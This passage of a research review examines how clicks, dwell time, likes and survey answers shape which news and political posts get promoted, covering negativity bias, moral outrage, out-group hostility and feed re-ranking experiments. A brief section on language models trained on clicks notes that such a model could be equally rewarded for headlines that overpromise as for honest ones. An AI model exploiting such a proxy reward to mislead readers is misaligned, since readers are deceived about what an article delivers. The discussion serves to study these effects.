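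People vary widely around these averages. *People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market for happy stories* (Warren, 2019) reports that most participants reacted more strongly as a clip became more negative, but many showed no change or a weaker reaction. Country explained little of the difference. The negativity bias was not statistically significant in every country, according to *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* (University of Michigan). *Political divide* (University of Michigan) reports that a sizable minority of people reacted more to positive news. It also describes a follow-up on whether conservatives have a stronger negativity bias than liberals, in which the researchers instead found that reactions varied across the political spectrum.

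A site that shows every visitor the same winning headline will follow the average visitor's preferences, but a personalised ranker can respond to this variation. It can learn that one woman clicks on stories about disasters and her neighbour on stories about gorillas. With enough data on each of them, it could exploit the woman's negativity bias while giving her neighbour a cheerful feed.

A Dutch replication makes the average effect look less certain. Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, showed four of the original clips to students and other volunteers in Amsterdam and analysed the skin conductance of 97 of them. The effect of negativity went in the expected direction but was less than half the original size (0.019 standard deviations against 0.042) and not statistically significant. It also didn't differ significantly from the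 original estimate, so the replication neither confirms nor contradicts the finding. The researchers didn't record heart rate, so the result for attention remains untested.

Dubèl and colleagues also measured facial muscle activity and self-reported arousal. Negative clips made people tense the muscle that draws the eyebrows together, a sign of negative feeling, but people reported feeling more aroused by the positive clips. In both studies, participants watched whatever the researchers played. Their reactions in the laboratory are therefore only indirect evidence of whether they would keep watching at home, and watch time depends on that decision.

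### Noticing, clicking and lingering

People can also notice something without choosing to read it. *Attentional capture helps explain why moral and emotional content go viral* (Brady, Gantman and Van Bavel, 2020) reports laboratory experiments on the first moments of visual attention. People noticed moral and emotional words more readily than neutral ones, even when they had just been concentrating on an earlier word. Among nearly 50,000 political tweets, those whose words captured attention better in the laboratory also got more retweets. This second result is a correlation, so something else about the words could explain the retweets.

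At Upworthy, moral words lowered click rates and weakened the effect of negative words in the same headline. The two studies' findings can both be right. A moral word may attract attention but also reveal the story's message, which removes a reason to click. Or people may notice moral language and find it tiresome. Neither study tests these explanations, but together they suggest that a system trained on clicks won't necessarily promote whatever people notice first.

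Dwell time differs from noticing and clicking because it also records what people do when they don't click. Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured it separately from likes and shares in *Quantifying Attention via Dwell Time and Engagement in a Social Media Browsing Environment*. They built a feed resembling Facebook or Twitter and recruited 644 Americans to scroll through it. Each person saw 120 posts, mostly news headlines, half of them true and half false, and could like or share any of them. The site recorded how long each post stayed in view. Pressing a button takes time, so the researchers estimated how long each participant took to press one and subtracted that from the dwell time.

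A separate group rated the posts on eight qualities, such as how surprising, informative and likely to be true they were. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which looks for qualities that tend to go together, to reduce the eight ratings to a few dimensions. The two largest were credibility (true, informative and familiar) and sensationalism (surprising, provocative and less likely to be true). The results for one standard deviation of each were:

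| | Dwell time | Odds of a like or share |
|---|---|---|
| More credible | 1.7% shorter | 24% higher |
| More sensational | 3.9% longer | 20% lower |

The two kinds of signal favoured different posts. The same people gave both, in the same feed and about the same material, so a change of setting can't explain the difference. A ranker trained on this feed's dwell times would learn to promote surprising and provocative headlines, while one trained on its likes and shares would learn to promote credible ones.

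However, the effect on dwell time is very small. For someone who usually spends five seconds on a post, 3.9% is about a fifth of a second. The paper's coefficients imply that sensationalism added about 6% to the time people spent on posts they liked or shared, but only about 1% on posts they did neither to. So the extra time came partly from people who approved of the posts. Longer dwell times also made a like or share more likely, especially for sensational posts, and Epstein and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop.

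The likes and shares were also hypothetical. Nobody else could see them, and participants were asked whether they would consider sharing each post, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment shows that dwell time favours surprise, but not that it favours bad news. A headline about a miraculous rescue can be surprising and provocative too, and people may pause over a surprising claim to work out whether it is true.

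*Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* (Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan, 2026) makes a similar comparison with clicks. The researchers gave people two minutes in an imitation social media feed that cut off every post after about 100 characters. All the posts came from politicians, with equal numbers from the left and the right. A click on "Read more" counted as attention, and likes and shares were recorded separately. The researchers ran the study once in Britain and three times in the United States.

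People opened posts from both political sides but tended to like and share those they agreed with. With each standard deviation further to the right in a person's politics, the odds of opening a right-wing post rather than a left-wing one rose by only about 8%, while the odds for likes and shares nearly doubled. The study didn't measure negativity, and political cues may be plainer on real platforms, where readers recognise the names and see the pictures. But approval rewarded agreement far more than attention did, even in a feed of other people's posts. This supports the other half of the hypothesis in a setting where its defenders would not usually look for evidence.

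### Language models that write for clicks

A language model can write new headlines, so training it on clicks could push the wording further than any editor did. Researchers have begun to use Upworthy's headline tests for this kind of work. *LOLA* (2024) combines a language model with an algorithm that learns from headline tests as the results come in. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) tests whether commercial models can tell which of two Upworthy headlines got more clicks. It also has a model use the winning headlines to write a short description of the readers, including what attracts them and what puts them off.

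The figures in *LOLA* show that an average version in the archive got 3,569 impressions and 54 clicks, far too few to reveal the effect of one word. Like the ranker in the previous section, a model would have to find the pattern across many headlines.

Robertson and colleagues' estimates suggest that a model rewarded for Upworthy clicks would gain more from writing longer headlines and avoiding moral words than from adding negative words. If training succeeded, negativity would therefore probably not be the first thing the model learned. It would still gain something from preferring sad stories to happy ones, and harder training would exaggerate all of these habits together. This is only an inference from averages over headlines that people wrote, and a model that wrote its own could find something that works better.

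*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) similarly treats clickbait as ordinary techniques for attracting readers, taken too far. In its system, a language model rewrites headlines while two smaller models steer it, one towards features that should attract readers and the other away from clickbait. An editor can adjust the strength of each to get anything from a neutral paraphrase to a livelier headline. But the system's examples of clickbait were neutral headlines that a language model had exaggerated with a fixed set of tactics. The experiment can therefore show how to restrain a headline-writing model, but not which habits the model would have learned from real readers' clicks.

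People click on a headline before they read the article, so a model trained on real clicks to write headlines would get the same reward for a headline that promises more than the story delivers as for an honest one. More click data wouldn't fix this. Measuring time spent on the article would expose some of these headlines, because disappointed readers leave early, but it wouldn't catch a misleading article that is surprising enough to keep them reading.

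## Why do likes on social media reward moral outrage?

In political discussions on social media, likes often go to angry posts, so approval signals teach more than flattery. Suppose the woman who read about the tap water writes one post thanking the engineers who tested the supply and another calling the water company a disgrace. The second post gets twice as many likes, and her next post about the company is even angrier.

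In this example, the learner is the woman, not a trained ranking system. The likes change what she writes, and a ranker may then promote her angrier posts. In the Price equation, her learning belongs to the term for changes in the outputs, which the earlier calculations left out.

### How likes teach people to express outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) looked for this kind of learning on Twitter. They first needed a way to find outrage in millions of tweets. Five liberals and five conservatives judged each of 16,000 tweets about the Senate hearings for Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. A tweet counted as outraged if the writer seemed to be reacting to a violation of their own morals, to feel something like anger, disgust or contempt, and to blame someone or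 want them punished. Trained experts labelled another 10,000 tweets about four other controversies, including one in which United Airlines forcibly removed a passenger from an overbooked plane.

A neural network trained on all 26,000 tweets reached 75% accuracy. Its classifications matched a negative-sentiment classifier's in only 29% of cases, so it was not just detecting negativity.

The researchers then collected the full tweet histories of 7,331 users, 12.7 million tweets in all. About half had tweeted about Kavanaugh. The others had tweeted about the United Airlines passenger and were less politically engaged. The researchers tested whether the likes and shares a user's outraged tweets received on one day predicted how much outrage that user expressed the next day. They adjusted for the user's followers, frequency of tweeting, recent outrage and feedback on other tweets. The last adjustment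 matters because people tweet more of everything after they get more feedback.

When an outraged tweet got twice a user's usual number of likes and shares (10 instead of 5, for example), the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. This average effect is small, but it was weaker among people with longer histories on Twitter. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users had already done most of their learning. If so, the average understates how much newcomers learn.

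When the researchers repeated the analysis for negative sentiment in general, feedback had a smaller effect among the Kavanaugh users and no detectable effect among the United users. Likes and shares therefore seem to reinforce outrage more than negativity.

These results are correlations, and they combine likes with shares. The number of likes also depends on how many people see a tweet. Suppose a calm post reaches 100 people and 5% like it. An angry post starts an argument, so the ranker shows it to 400 people, and 3% like it. The angry post gets 12 likes and the calm one gets 5, although viewers approved of the angry one less often. Brady and colleagues adjusted for the number of followers but not for the number of people who saw each tweet. Some of the extra likes for outrage could therefore come from a ranker that shows arguments to more people, rather than from greater approval among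 viewers.

The British Psychological Society's summary, *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, quotes the study's senior author, Molly Crockett, calling amplified outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model". Her claim goes further than the data, since the researchers did not observe the ranking system or compare platforms with different business models.

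### Copying the people around you

People can also learn what to post by watching others. To study this norm learning, Brady and colleagues estimated the political views of the accounts that each user followed or was followed by, more than 27 million in total. Users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for their own views. They also responded less to likes and shares. Brady and colleagues think people in these networks can see from their feeds that outrage is normal, so they depend less on feedback about their own posts. But angry people may also choose extreme networks. The researchers also measured only how extreme each network was, not how much outrage it contained.

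Two experiments with 120 participants each tested the causes directly. In the first, the researchers told participants, all of them liberals, that they had joined a new network in a simulated version of Twitter. Each participant scrolled through 12 real tweets about political topics such as immigration. Half of the participants (the outrage group) saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half (the neutral group) saw none. Participants then made 30 choices between an outraged tweet and a neutral one on the same topic. They saw how many likes each choice received and could earn a bonus for collecting likes. Outraged tweets got more likes on average in both groups.

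The first choice, made before any feedback, measures norm learning. The outrage group favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about 5 to 1, while the neutral group favoured the neutral one by about 1.7 to 1. Over the 30 choices, both groups shifted towards outrage, but the neutral group shifted faster, with an odds ratio of 1.10 against 1.04 in the outrage group.

In the second experiment, each group earned more likes for the kind of tweet it had seen, so the neutral group earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose more of them. This means that likes reinforce whatever the audience approves of and have no built-in tendency to encourage outrage.

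The experiments only partly separate the two kinds of learning. In the outrage group's feed, the outraged tweets displayed about 250 likes each and the neutral ones about 25, so participants could have been copying what was popular as well as what was common. The outrage group also started with a strong preference for outrage, which left less room for likes to increase it. Still, the researchers controlled the likes, so the experiments are good evidence that likes can cause people to choose outrage.

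People may also misjudge the norm they are copying. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about what they had just posted, and asked other people to judge the same messages. The observers inferred more outrage than the users reported. A newcomer who matches the apparent mood of a network may therefore express more outrage than its members feel.

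### Do moral and emotional words spread further?

The researchers decided that outrage would get more likes in the experiments, so the experiments don't show whether real audiences reward it. Much of the evidence on real audiences concerns retweets rather than likes. In 2017, Brady and four other researchers reported that each moral-emotional word in a political tweet increased its retweets by about 20%, an effect they called moral contagion. These words include "kill" and "protest" but also "compassion", so they are only a rough measure of outrage.

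Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, got the same result from the original tweets, which were about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They applied the method to six other collections and found a positive effect in only two. For comparison, they invented an absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", in which tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. It did at least as well on the same tests. The table gives the change in a tweet's spread for each extra word or letter.

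| Topic | Tweets | Per moral-emotional word | Per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | No clear effect | +1% |
| Brexit | 5,660 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Women's March | 3,778 | No clear effect | −11% |

When Burton and colleagues added the original study's controls, such as whether a tweet contained a link, the correlation between the letter X and retweets disappeared in the COVID-19 tweets but remained in the Mueller report tweets. The other four collections lacked the necessary data. The researchers argue that a large collection of tweets contains many accidental correlations like this one, so a significant result that reappears in new data can still be meaningless.

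Of the four failures, though, the #MeToo result is the strongest evidence against moral contagion, because the collection is large and the effect ran in the opposite direction. The Brexit and Women's March collections are so small that their results are compatible with an effect of 12% per word. The election collection contains only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it is poorly suited to studying why some tweets spread and others don't.

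The original team responded with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), which reports a preregistered replication, with the method set in advance, and combines its result with the other available studies. The replication found an effect of 15% per word across 849,266 observations. The average across studies was 12% according to the university's summary, or 13% according to *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, FORRT's record of attempts to replicate the 2017 study. The team also found the effect when they used a language model, GPT-3.5, instead of a word list to identify moral-emotional content.

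Word lists are a weakness in this research. Burton and colleagues found that the lists predicted human judgements of moral expression well for #MeToo tweets but did little better than chance on hate speech. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, therefore used a language model to measure moral content in all nine collections, three from the original study and six from Burton and colleagues. They found a significant positive effect in seven. Using the language model changed the #MeToo effect from negative to positive, with morally framed tweets getting nearly twice as many retweets.

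That work is still in progress. Cheng and colleagues measured whether a tweet had a moral frame, not how many moral-emotional words it contained, so their much larger effects aren't comparable with 12% per word. In their tests, the language model matched human labels 72% of the time, a modest improvement over 68–70% for the word lists.

Together, these studies make it likely that political posts with moral language are shared more widely on average. They don't establish that the language causes the sharing, since important events could prompt both. A meta-analysis of correlations estimates their size more precisely, but it doesn't remove this kind of confounding.

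The effect also varies by topic. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) examined Chinese social media and found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people framed an issue as the fault of individuals. The effect weakened or reversed for questions about how institutions are run. This may be because outrage needs someone to blame.

### Which reactions do posts about the other side get?

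Mentions of political opponents predict sharing much better than moral-emotional words do. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets from American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from before the 2020 election. They counted words for each political side, such as "leftist", "Republican" and the names of politicians. For a conservative account, words about liberals are out-group words and words about conservatives are in-group words.

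On average, each out-group word came with 67% more shares or retweets. Each negative word came with 14% more and each moral-emotional word with 10% more, while in-group words had no significant effect. The out-group effect was about 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress.

Facebook also let people choose between six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The table gives the change associated with each additional word, for Facebook posts only.

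| Account | Shares, per out-group word | Angry reactions, per out-group word | Love reactions, per in-group word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal news outlets | +57% | +233% | +66% |
| Conservative news outlets | +35% | +83% | +126% |
| Democrats in Congress | +58% | +124% | +23% |
| Republicans in Congress | +65% | +68% | +32% |

On average, an out-group word more than doubled the number of angry reactions on Facebook but had no significant effect on love reactions. An in-group word raised love reactions by 57% and had no significant effect on angry ones. For news outlets, each out-group word came with nearly three times as many "haha" reactions on liberal pages and about two and a half times as many on conservative pages, which suggests mockery. Out-group words also strongly predicted comments.

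Rathje and colleagues don't list the plain like among the reactions that out-group words strongly predict. The evidence that ordinary likes reward hostility comes more from other work, including earlier research they cite, which found that politicians' Facebook posts expressing "indignant disagreement" received more likes and shares. Counting all these reactions as approval hides a difference between them, because a system trained on hearts would promote posts that celebrate one's own party, while a system trained on angry faces would promote posts about the other party.

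These are correlations in a large collection of posts, so the XYZ objection applies here too. But if the count of out-group words predicted sharing only because of something like post length, the count of in-group words should have predicted it too, and it didn't. The out-group effect also appeared in all eight collections, on both platforms and for both parties.

A bigger problem is that the researchers counted mentions of opponents rather than attacks on them. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet simply announced that President Trump had been impeached, which was important news as well as bad for the other side. Each use of a general label such as "leftist" or "right-wing" came with 91% more shares, so Trump's fame can't be the whole explanation. The angry and laughing reactions suggest that many readers did respond with hostility, but the study can't separate hostile posts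 from newsworthy ones.

### What a like on an angry post expresses

When the woman gives a chatbot a thumbs-up for praising her bakery plan, she approves of an answer about herself. When she taps the angry face under a post about a politician, she is probably angry with the politician and agrees with the person who posted it. Her approval goes to her own side, and the hostility goes to a third party who isn't in the conversation. (Rathje and colleagues couldn't see who reacted, so some of the angry faces may have come from opponents who objected to the post itself.)

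Her reaction is also public. Rathje and colleagues explain their results with social identity theory, in which people who are thinking of themselves as group members tend to favour their group and distinguish it from rival groups. In a polarised country, sharing an attack on the other side is an easy way to display loyalty. Rathje and colleagues point out that the *New York Times* articles people email most, and so share privately, tend to be more positive. Similarly, people who liked headlines privately in Epstein and colleagues' experimental feed favoured credible ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of publicity, since the material was also different.

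Some people may be less willing to share a post they agree with if it doesn't sound as if it came from their own side. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes a study in which liberals were less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights when it used moral language more typical of conservatives. Conservatives shared a message against abortion rights about equally often whatever its moral language.

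If likes and shares express loyalty, hostility should lose some of its advantage when loyalty calls for supporting one's own side instead. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) tested this with two events in July 2024, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and the end of Joe Biden's campaign. Hostility towards the other side was normally the strongest predictor of engagement with partisan accounts, for both Republicans and Democrats. Immediately after a threat to a party's leadership, solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive. The paper presents this as an extension of earlier findings about more violent threats, including the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine, for which *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* compared posts from the six months before and after.

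This is some of the best evidence that the feedback channel doesn't by itself determine which bias is rewarded. People had the same ways of reacting before and after each event, but the kinds of posts that got those reactions changed within days, so something about the audience's situation must have caused the change.

A like on an outraged post may encourage outrage in the next reader as well as the poster. According to PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study*, visible counts of likes and shares act as a cue to which threats people should worry about. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* reports that people feel more punitive when they believe that others condemn the same act. But Daniel Effron and William Brady argue, in an abstract reprinted in Lewis (2025), *Normalizing*, that repeatedly hearing the same news of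 wrongdoing can dull people's emotional response and reduce their condemnation.

People can publicly endorse an angry post without wanting more of them, or even caring enough to act. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study of over a million social media posts linking to Change.org petitions. Outrage helped the petitions spread but didn't always lead people to sign them. Rathje and colleagues note that people also say in surveys that they don't want political leaders to express partisan hostility. A later review, *Psychology of virality* (Rathje and Van Bavel), calls this the paradox of virality, meaning that widely shared content is often not widely liked, in the sense of what people think of it rather than whether they click the like button.

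Some researchers describe outrage as a way to seek status. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) proposes that moral posts attract attention, which gives people a reason to become more extreme. The paper is theoretical, and it describes the link to reward processing in the brain as still hypothetical.

Evidence on partisan sharing gives some support to the argument that such likes still reward agreement. The argument also fits the finding that likes and shares reinforced outrage more reliably than general negativity, since sadness, unlike outrage, doesn't show whose side someone is on. But in a political feed, posts that agree with the reader are often hostile. Knowing that a system learns from approval therefore gives some idea of whose views it will favour, but not of whether it will express them with hostility.

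### Trust and distrust buttons

If people post whatever earns approval, changing what the approval button means should change what they post. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation* (Globig, Holtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this in six experiments with 951 participants. The experiments measured whether people shared true or false posts, so they don't show how changing the button would affect outrage.

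In the first experiment, 106 Americans saw 100 news posts from a fact-checking website, half true and half false, and could respond to each with "like", "dislike", "trust" or "distrust". The researchers measured discernment, which for the positive buttons is the share of true posts that got the reaction minus the share of false posts that got it, and for the negative buttons is the reverse. Discernment was about 13 percentage points for trust and distrust, but only 5 for like and dislike. Someone may dislike a true report that the other party won an election, but it would be odd to distrust it for that reason. Both Democrats and Republicans were more discerning with the trust and distrust buttons, though the improvement was larger among Democrats.

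In the second experiment, 288 new participants saw the same posts and chose whether to share each one. Some then saw how many people had supposedly just trusted the post. Others saw the number of distrusts, likes or dislikes, or got no feedback. The numbers came from the first experiment. A third experiment, with 391 participants, showed the positive and negative counts together and used 40 posts that Democrats and Republicans had trusted to a similar degree. The table gives the percentage of true posts that participants shared minus the percentage of false posts they shared.

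| Feedback | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 |
| Likes or dislikes (both in the third) | 9 | 4 |
| Trusts or distrusts (both in the third) | 18 | 10 |

Likes and dislikes didn't significantly change discernment compared with no feedback, while trusts and distrusts made it roughly twice as high as likes and dislikes did. The other three experiments replicated these results. People also didn't share less. In the third experiment, they shared 36% of posts with trust feedback, 30% with like feedback and 26% with none.

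Globig and colleagues then used a drift-diffusion model to investigate why the buttons worked. The model treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence to a threshold. A higher threshold means people wait for more evidence before they choose, and a higher drift rate means the evidence pushes them more strongly towards sharing true posts and skipping false ones. Compared with like feedback, trust feedback roughly doubled the drift rate in the second experiment and tripled it in the third, but left the threshold about the same. So participants seem to have given more weight to whatever suggested that a post was true or false, rather than becoming more cautious.

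A trust button and a like button both signal approval, but posters in these experiments learned different things from them. Knowing that a signal measures approval is therefore not enough to predict what a system will learn, because the result also depends on the question people think they are answering. However, the trust counts came from people who reacted to posts on their own, with no followers to impress. On a real platform, where friends and opponents could see who trusted what, some people might start to press "trust" for their own side and "distrust" for the other. The new buttons would then reward much the same posts as the old ones.

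## What changes when a feed is ranked by approval instead of attention?

The trust buttons changed what people chose to share. To isolate a signal's effect on a feed, researchers need to keep the readers and posts the same and change only the rule that decides which posts appear. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, came close to this with people's own Twitter timelines.

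### Re-ranking people's own timelines

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them (the engagement timeline). The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed (the chronological timeline). The two lists shared about two tweets, so most people had slightly fewer than 20 tweets to judge.

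Participants saw the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether it was political and, if so, which way it leaned and whether it expressed hostility towards people on the left or the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, answering yes, no or indifferent.

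The researchers then built a third timeline, the stated-preference timeline, from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for a no, and took the ten with the most points, breaking ties at random. This analysis was exploratory and, unlike the main audit, wasn't preregistered. Twitter never deployed the new ranking, and no users scrolled through the resulting timeline.

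The results in the table come from the supplement to Milli, Carroll and colleagues' 2023 preprint of the same title. Each figure is the difference from the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

| | Engagement timeline | Stated-preference timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Sadness in the tweets | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 | +0.04 |
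| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 |

The stated-preference timeline was slightly angrier and more partisan than the chronological one, but the gap was much smaller than for the engagement timeline. Tweets expressing hostility towards the other political side made up about 8.5% of the chronological timeline, 9.3% of the stated-preference timeline and 11.6% of the engagement timeline.

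Twitter's algorithm also did little to give people what they said they wanted. Participants rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations above the chronological ones, and its political tweets 0.18 below. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self predicts this kind of gap.

The feed became less hostile after its ranking switched to survey answers. If it had stayed just as hostile, that would have counted against the hypothesis. The readers and the pool of tweets stayed the same, so a different audience can't explain the change.

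### Which hostility disappeared

Almost all of the fall in hostility in the stated-preference timeline was a drop in attacks on the reader's own side. That timeline also had a smaller proportion of tweets from the reader's political opponents than either of the other timelines. Hostility towards the opponents hardly changed, appearing in 34% of the political tweets in the engagement timeline and 33% of those in the stated-preference timeline.

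Suppose the woman who read about the tap water is a Democrat and her timeline follows the average. Ranking by what she said she wanted would remove many Republican attacks on Democrats, but Democratic attacks on Republicans would still make up about a third of her political tweets. Survey answers therefore favored posts the reader agreed with, much as likes and shares did in Barrie and colleagues' experimental feed, and ranking by those answers left hostile posts in the timeline when they matched the reader's views.

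The stated-preference timeline had a larger proportion of tweets that leaned towards the reader's side than the engagement timeline, but not a larger proportion of attacks on the other side. In this study, only a tweet that leaned towards the reader's side could count as such an attack, so the own-side tweets in the stated-preference timeline must have been slightly less hostile, on average, than those in the engagement timeline. The larger proportion of own-side tweets therefore doesn't mean that people asked for attacks on their opponents.

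Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that took half a point off any tweet that expressed out-group animosity. A hostile tweet that the reader wanted still scored 0.5, ahead of any tweet she was indifferent to, so the penalty only affected the order of tweets she had rated the same. Even so, the share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents fell to 17%, and the timeline matched people's stated preferences just as well.

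The variant could do this because participants said yes so often. The ten tweets in the original stated-preference timeline averaged 0.89 points out of 1, and many of the places were filled at random. The survey allowed only three answers, so it couldn't show whether someone who said yes to both an angry tweet and a calm one preferred the calm one. A finer scale might have reduced or increased hostility towards opponents.

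A platform can also reduce hostility without asking readers about each post. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment, covering roughly 20 million posts, with an algorithm that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts and more to constructive dialogue. According to the university, the algorithm cut people's exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform. This suggests that people don't need hostility to enjoy a feed, but it doesn't test the hypothesis, because the algorithm acted on the posts' own features.

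### How clean is the comparison?

Twitter's algorithm learned from public reactions as well as attention. In April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. So the study compares a mixture of attention and public reactions with a private survey answer. The survey also asked about future tweets, while a reply or retweet is a reaction to the current one. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

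Replies may be especially important because Twitter weighted them heavily. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* reports that X's feed amplifies content that conflicts with many users' values, particularly Democrats'. The researchers suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm learns from those replies to show them more such posts. They haven't yet tested this explanation causally. If it is right, many of the opponents' tweets in the engagement timeline were there because people argue with them, a different bias from lingering over bad news.

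The small pool of tweets is another limitation. Twitter's algorithm had selected about half of them, and people might have said they wanted civil tweets from the other side if the pool had included more. Participants also judged the hostility of the same tweets they said they did or didn't want, and they may have been quicker to call a tweet hostile if they disliked it. The results for the engagement timeline were similar when the language model GPT-4 labelled the tweets instead, so this possible bias is a greater concern for the stated-preference results.

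The preference for one's own side may not hold for every kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their finding with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Agan and her colleagues argued that algorithms copy the biases of quick, automatic behaviour. People may favour their political side more deliberately, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove the preference.

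It may not hold for all political material either. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation (2026)* reports that young adults who arranged their own news feeds included about as much content from across the political divide as an engagement-maximising feed did. Otherwise, their feeds were less similar to that feed than randomly ordered ones were. The participants also said they wanted politically diverse perspectives. Arranging a whole feed may make people think about balance in a way that saying yes or no to one tweet doesn't.

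### Facebook's weights for emoji reactions

In 2017, Facebook changed its approval signals by counting each emoji reaction as five likes, without asking anyone what they wanted to see. The *Washington Post* revealed this in October 2021, using internal company documents. The weight applied to "love", "sad" and "wow" as well as "angry", according to Nieman Lab (2021). Facebook wanted to promote posts that got people to interact, but a staff member warned that feeds could end up with a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

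Suppose a photo of a school concert gets 100 likes, while a post about a dishonest councillor gets 40 likes and 20 angry faces. If every reaction counts the same, the photo ranks higher, with 100 points to 60. If an angry face counts five times as much as a like, the post about the councillor ranks higher, with 140 points to 100.

Fortune (2021) presented this sort of arithmetic as the basic formula behind the spread of anger on Facebook. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the other reactions had the same weight, and that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", the least-used reaction. So across Facebook, the change helped posts that people loved far more than posts that angered them.

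That correction is fair, but site-wide totals don't show what happened to political posts. In Rathje and colleagues' data, mentions of the other side came with anger reactions and mentions of one's own side with love reactions. Giving both reactions five times the weight of a like would therefore favour attacks on opponents and celebrations of one's own party over political posts that people only liked.

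Facebook changed other weights too. In 2018 it adopted a score for "meaningful social interactions", which included likes but gave more weight to comments, shares and other reactions, according to *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*, a summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. The same argument can produce comments, shares and angry faces, so it's impossible to tell from this history how much the angry face mattered on its own.

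*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review based on a workshop with researchers and staff from seven large platforms, reports Facebook's own tests of the 2018 change. The number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Neither result suggests that the new score filled feeds with anger, but these broad measures may not be sensitive enough to detect that. The workshop participants agreed that even large ranking changes rarely affect such measures.

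Facebook later undid parts of this. It reduced the weight of the angry face to zero, as the Cato Institute notes, and so stopped treating it like the heart, although both are approval signals. In 2021 it also stopped using predicted comments or shares to promote political posts, according to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

### What platforms have learned from surveys

Milli and colleagues only simulated a feed that used survey answers, but platforms have used survey answers in real feeds for years. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did so. Platforms usually ask a random sample of users about a particular item, such as whether a post was worth their time. Because the platform chooses whom to ask, a small group of very active users dominates the answers less than it dominates clicks and likes.

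Approval is hard to rank by because people leave almost every item unrated. Platforms therefore train models to predict how each person would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between the predictions and the real answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Milli and colleagues used people's actual answers, so a live feed that relied on predictions would probably show a smaller effect than they found.

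In 2012, YouTube changed from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time, both of which are attention signals. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run. Later, YouTube began to ask viewers what they thought of individual videos, and by 2019 it was ranking videos partly by a neural network's predictions of their answers.

Ratings are also biased, because people rarely give less than four out of five. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly positive answers: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". A system that used the raw answers would count nearly every video as a success.

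The wording of the question also matters. Several workshop participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would anger others. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Results like this may make surveys look better than they are. Some platforms tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. If a platform selects its questions this way, the improvement partly reflects the platform's judgement of what is good, not only its users'.

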